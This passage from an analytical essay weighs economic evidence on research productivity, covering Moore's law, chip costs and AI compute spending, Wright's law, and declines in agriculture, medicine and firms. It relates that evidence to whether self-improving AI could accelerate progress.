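Guzey and colleagues themselves think it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed for each doubling stayed constant. They offer the exercise to show that plausible corrections could add up. But only the first adjustment uses data on the companies in question, and the sizes of the second and fourth are assumptions.

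The argument about talent is better supported. Studies of mathematically gifted young people found that those in the top 0.25% were at least six times as likely to have a patent as those between the top 0.75% and the top 1%. Bloom and colleagues answer that wages already adjust for talent, but this works only if pay closely reflects ability. Guzey and colleagues point out that Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate. One example doesn't show how large the problem is, but pay probably understates the differences in ability between researchers.

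In a September 2021 reply, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really believes that as many researchers of constant quality worked on Moore's law worldwide in 1975 as in 2005. This is a fair answer to the claim that research productivity may not have fallen, but it doesn't settle how far productivity fell, which determines r.

These criticisms strengthen the case for acceleration. If research effort grew less than Bloom and colleagues estimate, each doubling of effort produced more progress. The first two adjustments alone would raise r from about 5 to almost 11. A defender of the singularity hypothesis can consistently use these criticisms to dismiss Thorstad's figure, but a sceptic who accepts them loses much of the evidence that chip research became less productive.

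The blog Nintil questions the choice of companies. Intel spends far more on research than any other company in the sample, which also includes companies such as Broadcom that may never have made a record-setting processor. Intel's research budget grew 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD's grew only 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors later improved much faster. Perhaps Intel became worse at research, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. But AMD pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture its chips, so AMD's budget leaves out much of the work of making transistors smaller.

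Nintil therefore repeated the calculation with only TSMC and the equipment makers, which make chips or chipmaking machines but do not design processors. Their spending rose almost 16-fold between 1995 and 2015, while American graduates' wages nearly doubled, so effective research rose about 8-fold. Nintil concludes that the original result stands and notes that this increase matches the paper's narrow estimate.

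The match is a coincidence, because the narrow estimate covers 43 years and Nintil's covers 20. Research in Nintil's sample grew by about 10% a year, twice as fast as in the narrow measure. Transistor counts doubled ten times while research effort doubled three times, which gives an r of about 3.3. That figure may be too low for the industry as a whole, since TSMC grew partly by taking over manufacturing that companies such as AMD used to do themselves.

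Other omissions could make r look too high. In the earlier draft, leaving out equipment makers reduced the increase in research from 78-fold to 25-fold, because much of the work had moved to these suppliers. Bloom and colleagues count chip makers and equipment makers, but not universities, government laboratories or companies that specialise in chip design software. Public research is hard to add. The US government had no official list of its semiconductor research programmes, so SIA, the American chip industry's trade association, had to compile one (SIA, *Sparking Innovation*, 2020).

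Bloom and colleagues reply that help from outside the industry would make its researchers look more productive, so it can't explain why measured productivity fell. This argument supports their main conclusion but not the value of r. If the research they left out grew faster than the research they counted, total effort rose by more than 18-fold and r is below 5.

Chip companies spend part of their research budgets on computers, and a dollar bought vastly more computing in 2014 than in 1971. Bloom and colleagues use wages to convert spending into numbers of researchers, so they count this improvement as higher research productivity rather than extra effort. The r of 5 therefore already includes some of the help that better chips gave to chip research, and a forecast that adds all of that help counts part of it twice.

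Even so, no plausible recount of research would bring r down to 1. For r to be 1, research effort must have doubled 21 times, a three-million-fold increase. Even the 1,382-fold increase that the early draft reported for Intel and AMD would leave r at about 2.

### Whether transistors are the right measure of progress

A high r is much more vulnerable to a change in the measure of progress. With the same research and the same chips, r would be about 2.5 instead of 5 if what people care about rose only with the square root of the transistor count, because it would double half as often. If it rose only with the tenth root, r would be about 0.5, below the threshold for acceleration.

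Whether to measure progress in percentages or in absolute amounts is a separate question. Guzey and colleagues calculate that if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that ideas have no natural unit, but say they are asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The value of r is 5 with either measure, because r compares doublings with doublings.

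The transistor count is also one of the most favourable measures of chip progress. Nintil remarks that it has kept growing exponentially while other measures have slowed. Using it gives a cautious estimate of the fall in research productivity but a generous estimate of r, because a slower-growing measure would show a larger fall and a lower r. Assuming constant growth of 35% has the same two effects. If a doubling had taken three years instead of two, r would be about 3.4. The count can also rise because chips get larger, even if engineers pack the transistors no more tightly.

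On the other hand, some of the research that Bloom and colleagues count was aimed at goals other than increasing the number of transistors, such as using less energy. Counting it would make the estimate of r too low. Nintil's result for TSMC and its suppliers suggests that this does not fully explain the rise in effort, since those companies do not design processors and still increased their research eightfold in 20 years.

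In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues also report a broader measure, the productivity of the American chip industry, or how much it produces from given amounts of labour, equipment and materials. With either alternative adjustment to spending, research productivity on this measure fell by about 4.5% a year between 1975 and 2011, and β was 0.3. That implies an r of about 3, lower than for transistor counts but still well above 1.

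Few estimates of research productivity go past 2014, and the progress of chips is easier to track than the research behind it. Longterm Wiki gives doubling times for graphics processors, which do much of the computation in AI. Their calculating speed doubles about every 2.3 years and their speed per dollar about every 2.1 years. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory, doubles only about every 4.1 years.

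If research effort still doubled every ten years, as it did up to 2014, these trends would imply an r of about 4.5 for speed, 4.9 for speed per dollar and 2.5 for memory bandwidth. The memory bandwidth figure matters most for AI systems that spend much of their time waiting for data. All three would be lower if chip research has grown faster since 2014. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites some of the data needed to check this, namely the research spending of Intel and AMD up to 2023. But data from two companies can't show how much research grew across the industry, as the table of alternative measures makes clear.

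### What the chip figures mean for AI

The r of 5 matters for AI only if better chips increase research on chips by running more AI researchers. Even a weak effect could be enough, because at an r of 5 each doubling of chip performance has to add only a fifth of a doubling, or about 15%, to research effort. Thorstad correctly objects that a computer with twice the transistors is not twice as intelligent, but this does not rule out acceleration. A sceptic would have to argue that doubling chip performance adds less than 15% to effective research, either because AI does too little of the work or because extra computing does not help much with it.

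Davidson and colleagues make a similar calculation for the whole economy. In their model, growth becomes explosive if this sum is greater than 1:

0.5 × (share of general research automated) + (share of production automated) + (share of software research automated) + 5 × (share of chip research automated)

The 5 is the r from Moore's law and is by far the largest weight in the sum, so automating just over a fifth of chip research would be enough even if AI automated nothing else. If r were 2.5, the required share would be two-fifths.

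In Davidson and colleagues' model, a share of 20% means that doubling AI labour raises total research effort by about 15%. This is a much stronger condition than performing 20% of the individual steps. Computers, for example, have long done most of the calculations in chip design without making Moore's law accelerate. The model also assumes that plentiful AI labour can partly make up for scarce human labour. If some step in chip research needs people or slow experiments that nothing can replace, the model's condition is too easy to meet.

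The simple condition also assumes that equipment wears out completely and that new equipment replaces it at once. But an improved chip design adds no research effort until a factory has made the chips and someone has installed them. A high r for chips is therefore compatible with acceleration over years, but it gives little support to Bostrom's picture of an explosion within months.

The chip figure is also weak evidence about a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed and all progress comes from better algorithms and data. Assessing that scenario requires a separate estimate of r for software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same ratio of λ to β to assess how fast AI might improve, and warns that good estimates for the most advanced AI systems are hard to obtain.

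## The rising cost of better chips

Besides research, companies have to pay for factories, machines and designs to make better chips, and physics limits what they can build. Thorstad argues that hardware progress is running short of capital, energy and room to shrink components. Yet the world's stock of AI computing power has more than tripled every year since 2022. Most of that growth came from buying more chips, and a smaller part came from better chips.

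### Factories, machines and designs

Chip makers name each generation of manufacturing after a length in nanometres, such as 65 or 5, and smaller numbers mean denser chips. In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), Khan and Mann of Georgetown University estimated that the cost of a leading factory was rising by 11% a year and the cost of designing a leading chip by 24%, while chip sales were growing by only 7%.

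| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Designing an advanced chip | about $29 million (65 nm) | about $540 million (5 nm) |
| One EUV lithography machine | about €107 million (2019) | about €190 million (2024) |
| TSMC's yearly spending on plant and equipment | $14.9 billion (2019) | $40.9 billion (2025) |
| Companies making the most advanced chips | more than 20 (about 2001) | 3 (2025) |

The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated the design costs. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The prices in the table are ASML's revenue from these machines divided by the number it sold. TSMC's spending rose partly because it built more factories, so the increase overstates how much the cost of each factory rose. The three remaining companies are TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

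The cost of a factory rises 11% a year, so it doubles every six or seven years. Transistor counts doubled about three times in each such period, so rising factory costs alone don't show that progress is ending. But they mean that fewer companies can afford to compete and that each new generation of chips needs a larger market to pay for it. Smartphones provided much of that market in the 2010s, and AI now provides a growing share.

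With so few suppliers, one shortage can hold up the whole industry. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, was probably the tightest constraint in late 2025, and most of it comes from three companies.

### What stopped and what continued

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by 30%, it takes up half the area, switches about 40% faster and uses half the power. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same space without producing more heat.

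This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005. Engineers could not lower the voltage much further, because too much current leaked through transistors that were switched off. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors and raising their speed by the same amounts as before doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Chip makers therefore largely stopped raising the speed of individual processors and used the extra transistors to do more calculations at the same time.

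Many programs gain little from this because each step has to wait for the one before. AI gains a great deal because running a neural network is mostly multiplications that can be done at the same time. The end of Dennard scaling therefore hurt AI much less than it hurt ordinary computing.

Heat is still a problem. Nvidia's leading AI chip drew 400 watts in 2020 and 700 watts in 2022, and Epoch AI puts a current chip at around 1,000 watts. Computation per watt has also risen, but Epoch AI's figures for the rate conflict. It gives both a gain of 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies 29% a year. Its comparison of an Nvidia chip from 2024 with one from 2020 implies about 32%, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds 34% for the leading supercomputers. About a third a year seems the best estimate.

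Transistors have kept shrinking, but by less with each generation. TSMC advertised 80% more logic circuits in a given area for its 5-nanometre generation, introduced in 2020, and 60% more for the next one. For the 2-nanometre generation, which entered production in 2025, it advertised about 15% more transistors in a given area for a typical chip. The last figure is not fully comparable with the others because it includes memory cells, which have almost stopped shrinking.

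Transistors have also stopped getting much cheaper, at least for buyers of AI chips. Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and had 15.3 billion transistors, or about $370 per billion transistors. Its successor in 2022 cost $34,000 and had 80 billion, or about $425 per billion. After inflation, the price per transistor hardly changed, though these prices include memory and Nvidia's profit, so the cost of making a transistor may have fallen. Epoch AI finds that the 2022 chip did 17 times as much computation per dollar, so nearly all of that improvement came from using transistors better.

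One way to use chips better is to calculate with less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. The three halvings from 32 to 4 make a chip about eight times faster. Epoch AI thinks this source of progress is nearly exhausted, because numbers much shorter than 4 bits aren't useful.

Even so, performance per dollar has kept rising. Epoch AI finds it has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, a gain of 32% a year. In a separate analysis of the chips customers bought, Epoch AI finds faster growth since 2023, about 49% a year (plausible range 36% to 66%). This second estimate multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it uses for each number, so switching to less precise numbers does not by itself count as an improvement.

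The 49% is less certain than the longer trend because it covers only three years and one major change of chip generation. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The measure also depends on profit margins. Google's chips appear to be several times better value than Nvidia's, partly because the analysis uses what Google pays to have its chips made but what Nvidia charges customers. If competition forced Nvidia to cut prices, performance per dollar would jump without any advance in technology.

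### Whether Moore's law has ended

Thorstad writes that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it already has. He cites four works published between 2011 and 2020, none of them a survey of forecasters. But such pessimism was common at the time. In a roadmap published in 2016, the chip industry itself predicted that companies would stop shrinking transistors after 2021, because doing so would no longer be economical, and would stack them in layers instead.

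TSMC has since introduced two denser generations, in 2022 and 2025, so that forecast was too pessimistic. Whether Moore's law survived depends on the measure used. Thorstad describes the law's demise, but he also notes that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 50 years, which matches the pace of Moore's law.

But the chip with 114 billion transistors, Apple's M1 Ultra, is two pieces of silicon joined in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell is built the same way. The transistor count of Nvidia's leading chip rose from 15.3 billion in 2016 to 208 billion in 2024, doubling about every two years. Each of Blackwell's two pieces has only 104 billion, so the count per piece of silicon took nearly three years to double. Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, gave a similar estimate of the doubling time in 2023.

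Thorstad is therefore right that the traditional form of Moore's law, in which the number of transistors on each piece of silicon doubles every two years at little extra cost, has ended. Joining pieces of silicon in one package has kept the total transistor count on trend, but each added piece adds to the cost.

His argument from physics is weaker. He says the best transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, but that is true at most of their thinnest parts. In the 5-nanometre generation, neighbouring transistors are about 50 nanometres apart, or a few hundred atoms. Transistors can shrink further before reaching physical limits than the names of the generations suggest.

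Hardware progress has continued past the end of traditional Moore's law. Thorstad treats the slowdown in hardware as evidence about self-improving AI, but for that purpose computation per dollar matters more than transistor density, and it has not clearly slowed. A sceptic can still argue that it will, since lower precision was a one-time gain and specialised designs may be too. Progress would then depend on transistors, which now improve more slowly.

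### Better chips and more chips

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. This growth comes from higher spending as well as better performance per dollar, so it does not amount to a faster Moore's law. The table separates the two sources, using the quarterly sales data behind Epoch AI's analysis of performance per dollar. Spending is in 2025 dollars.

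| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold |

Over the two years, buyers spent five times as much and got 2.3 times as much performance for each dollar. Measured in doublings, about two-thirds of the growth in total performance came from spending. That share fell from about 85% in 2024 to less than half in 2025, when Blackwell chips arrived. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) find a larger role for spending in the United States. They estimate that spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025 and capacity by over 200%. At those rates, spending would account for about four-fifths of the growth.

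Growth in capacity is also slowing. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Either way, AI hardware is not accelerating in the stricter sense of a rising growth rate.

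However, counting calculations per second may understate recent progress. *AI chips*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate accounts for memory and for communication between chips, which often limit how fast an AI system runs.

### How long spending can keep growing

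Forecasts of AI spending have often been too low. In October 2024, the Brussels think tank Bruegel suggested that global spending on AI hardware could pass $1 trillion by the mid-2030s. By 2026, according to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, although this figure may include more than hardware. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's forecast for that year's AI investment rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

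But spending can't outgrow the economy forever. Epoch AI finds that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) has grown by about 70% a year since 2023. Suppose total AI investment is $1 trillion in 2026 and grows at that rate, while world output is about $120 trillion and grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

| Year | AI investment as a share of world output |
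|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.8% |
| 2028 | 2% |
| 2030 | 6% |
| 2032 | 15% |
| 2034 | 39% |
| 2036 | 103% |

The world invests about a quarter of its output in everything from houses to power stations. If AI investment grew by 70% a year, it would equal that total by about 2033. At half that rate, 35% a year, it would do so around 2039. The growth will have to slow well before either date, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

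If AI investment grew no faster than the economy, capacity would increase mainly because chips improved. With performance per dollar rising by 32% to 49% a year and the economy growing by 3% after inflation, capacity would double every 19 to 27 months. That would still be fast, but much slower than the present doubling time of seven to nine months.

Cunningham and colleagues list this problem among the best evidence against acceleration. Productivity may not grow fast enough to pay for ever more AI research, in which case companies would "run out of GDP". They attribute the argument to *Running out of GDP*, a paper by the economist Basil Halperin that had not yet appeared when they wrote in September 2026. The argument is plausible given the calculation above, but it applies to growth that depends on buying more chips and is weaker against a software intelligence explosion.

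Companies will run short of cash long before their spending reaches the limit of world output. The five companies' capital spending grew by 70% a year, while their cash from operations grew by 23%. Epoch AI calculated that on these trends their combined spending would overtake their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already done so, and Microsoft's would not until 2028. All five remain profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over many years, but they increasingly need outside money. The financial data company FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, new shares and large leases.

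The leading AI developers have so far avoided this limit by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that computing expenses are growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI points out that this can't continue once a few developers use most of the chips, because their growth will then depend on how many chips the world can make.

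Adding computing capacity takes time as well as money. A developer that once rented a few chips now has to wait for new data centres and chip factories, and Epoch AI expects these longer delays to slow growth too.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in computing power would affect AI progress. They measure progress by the time horizon, the human working time needed for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. In their model, more computing power helps directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through experiments that lead to better algorithms. If both uses of computing power grow at a steady rate, the time horizon grows at a rate proportional to it, so halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

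They applied this to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI would then manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay would be seven years for AI that completes such tasks 80% of the time. As a partial test, they compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training computation roughly as their model predicts, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest ones.

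The forecast can't show whether software could accelerate on its own, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, not the amount of research labour, limits algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. Their forecast is best read as applying to the case where AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips.

### Wright's law and a slowdown in investment

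The calculation of capacity doubling every 19 to 27 months assumes that chips would keep improving at the same rate after investment slowed. Moore's law, as a trend over time, suggests that they would. Another regularity, Wright's law, suggests that they would not. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. In general form:

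Cost of one unit = a × (total number ever produced)^−w

Here a is a constant and w measures how quickly costs fall with experience. A 20% fall per doubling corresponds to a w of about 0.32. Under this law, progress depends on how much an industry has produced, not on the passage of time by itself.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Wright's law and Moore's law in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and production records for 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware. They fitted each formula to the early part of a record and used it to predict the later part. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law did nearly as well because production in most of these industries grew exponentially. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, then costs fall by 20% every two years, which fits Moore's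 law too. The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes.

AI chips fit Wright's law surprisingly well. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and performance per dollar grows by 49%, the cost of computation falls by about 21% with each doubling of capacity, which is almost the same as Wright's figure for aeroplanes. Three years of data can't show that production caused the fall in cost, but they allow a rough estimate of what would happen if it did.

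If progress in AI chips depended only on time, performance per dollar would keep doubling every 1.7 years even if spending stayed at its current level. Under Wright's law, which ties progress to total production, the next doubling at that level of spending would take nearly four years and the one after that about fifteen, because each doubling of total production would take longer to pay for. In that case, a limit on investment would slow the growth of computing capacity both by reducing what companies spend and by slowing improvements in performance per dollar.

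Costs probably fall partly because manufacturers gain experience and partly because of a trend that would continue regardless of production. The two are hard to separate because cheaper products sell more, so low costs may also cause high production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer tried to separate them in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), using American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered weapons because it needed them, not because they had become cheap. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the underlying trend. If AI chips were similar, performance per dollar would still improve by at least 22% a year with flat spending, doubling in about three and a half years or less.

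Wright's law is also compatible with the finding that Moore's law required ever more research. Companies pay for research out of sales, so production and research usually rise together, and it is hard to tell which of them makes chips better. This matters for self-improving AI because, if research alone drives progress, millions of AI researchers could improve chip designs without any increase in factory spending. If production experience also matters, they would have to wait for factories to make the chips, and hardware could not improve much faster than the world could build it.

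## Research productivity in other industries, firms and countries

Chip research became eighteen times less productive, but its return to research (r) was still about 5 because transistor counts doubled so often. Bloom and colleagues also measured research productivity for crops, medicine, publicly traded companies and the whole American economy, and found that it fell in nearly every case. Outside chips, β was usually above 1, which puts r below the threshold for acceleration.

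| Case | Period | Increase in research effort | Annual change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | −5.1% | 3.4 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −7.3% | 6.3 |
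| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 7.3-fold | −4.4% | 3.8 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6.1-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 2.0-fold | −3.3% | 3.7 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% | – |
| Cancer, all publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | −0.6% | – |
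| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | −5.1% | – |
| Breast cancer, all publications | 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | −6.8% | – |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | −10.1% | – |
| Heart disease, all publications | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | −3.7% | – |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | −7.2% | – |
| Listed companies, by sales | three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 |
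| Listed companies, by market value | three decades | 3.1-fold | −9.2% | 0.9 |
| Listed companies, by employment | three decades | 4.0-fold | −14.5% | 1.8 |
| Listed companies, by sales per worker | three decades | 1.6-fold | −4.5% | 1.1 |

Bloom and colleagues calculated β as they did for chips. They did not calculate it for the medical cases because they did not measure medical progress as percentage growth.

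With λ at 1, r is 1/β, which is about 0.3 for the economy and between 0.14 and 0.4 for every measure of crops except one. Counting doublings directly gives somewhat different values where growth has slowed. Corn yields grew by about 1.4% a year while the wider measure of corn research grew by 4.2%, so this method gives an r of 0.33 instead of 0.22, though neither is close to 1.

### Crops and the whole economy

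Crops are among the easier cases to measure because governments have long kept good records of farming. Progress is growth in the average harvest per acre on American farms, smoothed to remove the effects of bad weather. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The narrow measure of research covers breeding and genetic modification, and the wide one adds work on pesticides and herbicides. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year, averaged over both measures.

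The results depend on how research is measured. Corn research grew 23-fold on the narrow measure but only about fivefold on the wide one. For cotton, the wide measure reverses the result, because research on that measure grew little and yields began to rise faster. Yields also depend on what farmers decide to plant and spend. But an OECD review notes that broader measures of American farm technology have slowed too, and that a changing climate or more pests can't easily explain the slowdown.

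In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues report a β of 1.5 or 1.6 for American agriculture as a whole when they count only American research, and 2.7 or 2.8 when they count research worldwide. The periods differ slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from whose research they count. American farmers benefit from foreign discoveries, so leaving out foreign research understates how much research their progress required.

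Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has also fallen across the US economy as a whole. Studies of single products could miss growth that comes from inventing new ones, as when electric power followed steam and semiconductors came later. The researchers therefore looked at total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, while the growth rate of total factor productivity fell by a little under half. Research productivity, which is that growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell 41-fold. At that rate of decline, the United States had to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

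The measure of research for the whole economy includes spending on films, music and books, but Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they counted only research and development, or the number of American researchers. Adding researchers in other rich countries, whose number grew 3.4-fold after 1981, would make the decline in research productivity about as large or larger. Other ways of adjusting for wages lower β to about 2.5, which still implies an r of only 0.4.

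Economists who defend constant research productivity also argue that a growing economy makes more kinds of products, so the total number of researchers can rise while the number working on each product stays the same. The crop figures are evidence against this explanation because research on corn, a single product, grew many times over.

### Medicine

Life expectancy in the United States has risen linearly since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured medical progress in years of life saved. They multiplied the share of deaths that a disease causes by the years of life lost per death and the percentage fall in the death rate. For example, if a disease causes 20% of deaths, each death takes away ten years of life, and the death rate falls by 5%, the gain is a tenth of a year per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people.

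Research effort was measured by the number of scientific publications about each disease, or only those that reported clinical trials. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but just over one year by 2006. For breast cancer, the number fell from about 16 years to less than one.

Counts of papers are a poor substitute for research budgets. If scientists now split the same work into more papers, effort has grown less than the number of papers. Productivity in cancer research falls by 5.1% a year when effort is measured by trials but only 0.6% when it is measured by all publications, so the size of the decline is quite uncertain. By both measures, cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then less productive. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas may get easier to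 find before they get harder.

Drug research has the best-known record of decline. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in total. They called this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. Their explanations included more cautious regulators and competition from older drugs that work well and are now cheap. Stricter regulation makes drugs more expensive to develop without making them harder to discover, so the 80-fold figure overstates how much harder discovery became.

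The decline then stopped. In the wage-adjusted series that Bloom and colleagues use, research productivity more than doubled between 2007 and 2014, from one-eleventh of its 1970 level to one-fifth. Scannell and other colleagues confirmed in 2020 that approvals per billion dollars had been rising since about 2010, and credited this partly to better information about the biology of diseases.

Counting new drugs gives one for a rare disease the same weight as one that millions of people take, so the value of new drugs may have recovered by less or more than their number. Still, the recovery shows that a field can become more productive again after half a century of decline, and a forecaster who extended the trend in 2007 would have missed it.

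### Companies in the United States, Germany and China

Because crops and diseases are only a few cases, Bloom and colleagues also examined companies listed on American stock markets. They compared each company's research budget with its growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker, decade by decade. Averaged over these measures, research productivity fell by about 9% a year. At that rate, achieving the same growth thirty years later takes about 15 times as many researchers.

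They report that research productivity fell in more than 85% of the companies they could follow for three or four decades, and in about 78% of the 1,712 companies with only two decades of sales data. In each group, fewer than 5% of companies had roughly constant productivity, the case that Romer's model predicts.

A company's growth measures ideas much less directly than a harvest or a transistor count does. Sales can rise because of a fashion or a merger. More seriously, successful companies tend to grow quickly when young and more slowly once they have won most of their market. In the sample that covers three decades, research budgets grew 3.8-fold and research productivity fell 9.2-fold, so sales growth must have dropped to about two-fifths of its earlier rate. Ageing companies would show some of this slowdown even if their researchers were as productive as ever.

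Bloom and colleagues also left out decades in which a company shrank, because innovation does not cause negative growth. Leaving them out could bias the result, but when they included those decades and counted the growth as 1% a year, research productivity still fell 7.9-fold over three decades. The exclusion therefore does not explain the fall, though this check does not solve the problem of ageing.

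The economists Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund repeated the company analysis for Germany and China in 2020, using about three decades of data, and found declining research productivity in both countries. This makes explanations specific to American markets or regulation less likely. China's decline is harder to interpret because its companies could at first grow by adopting technology from abroad. As they caught up, they had to develop more new ideas themselves, so their research productivity would have fallen even if new ideas had not become harder to find worldwide.

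### Whether exponential growth is the right yardstick

Because research productivity is based on percentage growth, a constant number of researchers who add the same amount every year would count as less and less productive.

The economist Brad DeLong thinks percentage growth is an odd standard. In *Must-Read* (2017), he points out that 25 doublings had made chips about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and that the next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density. He wasn't surprised that this would take 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling, which was the estimate at the time. A later note, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, repeats the question of why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

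Bloom and colleagues largely accept the point about definitions. They say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their study. They chose percentages because the growth models they wanted to test use them. This is a reasonable choice for a study of the singularity hypothesis, which requires growth that is at least exponential.

DeLong's objection also matters far less outside chips. Measuring absolute instead of percentage gains can turn a fall in research productivity into a rise only if the technology has improved enormously. Corn yields rose by only about 75% between 1969 and 2009, so the productivity of seed research still fell about 30-fold when measured in extra bushels per acre, compared with 52-fold in percentage terms. For the whole economy, where total factor productivity roughly tripled, the decline is about 14-fold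 instead of 41-fold.

Thomas Philippon's 2022 paper *Additive Growth* found that straight lines fit productivity in the United States and many other countries better than exponential curves do. He argues that new ideas add to existing productivity instead of multiplying it, so economists should never have expected constant percentage growth.

If Philippon is right that productivity grows linearly, Romer's model is wrong from the start, and a falling percentage growth rate needs no special explanation. But linear growth doesn't help the case for accelerating growth. If productivity rises by the same amount every year while research effort rises 23-fold, the gain per researcher falls 23-fold. Each doubling of productivity would also take longer than the last while research effort kept doubling, so r would keep falling.

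### Other reasons for a fall in measured productivity

When growth is steady, research productivity falls by the same factor as research effort rises. Anything that adds to research budgets without adding to growth therefore looks like ideas getting harder to find, so the doubts that Guzey and colleagues and Nintil raised about the chip data also apply elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may now spend more on defending their market position and, in their appendix, that drug companies may increasingly repeat one another's failed research.

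Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that as research expanded, it drew in people with less talent for it, and that this explains a substantial part of the decline in research productivity. The effect is temporary, because average ability stops falling once the share of workers in research stops growing. As with chips, dividing research spending by wages only partly corrects for the fall in ability.

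These explanations have different implications for AI. Every copy of an AI system has the same ability, so adding many copies would not lower average talent in the way Ekerdt and Wu describe. Copies could also share information about their failures, which firms usually keep secret. To the extent that weaker recruits and repeated dead ends caused the historical decline in research productivity, β overstates how fast AI researchers would run out of ideas. But some economists hold that researchers and laboratory equipment are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. If so, many AI researchers with a fixed stock of equipment might achieve less than the historical figures suggest.

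### Evidence from patents

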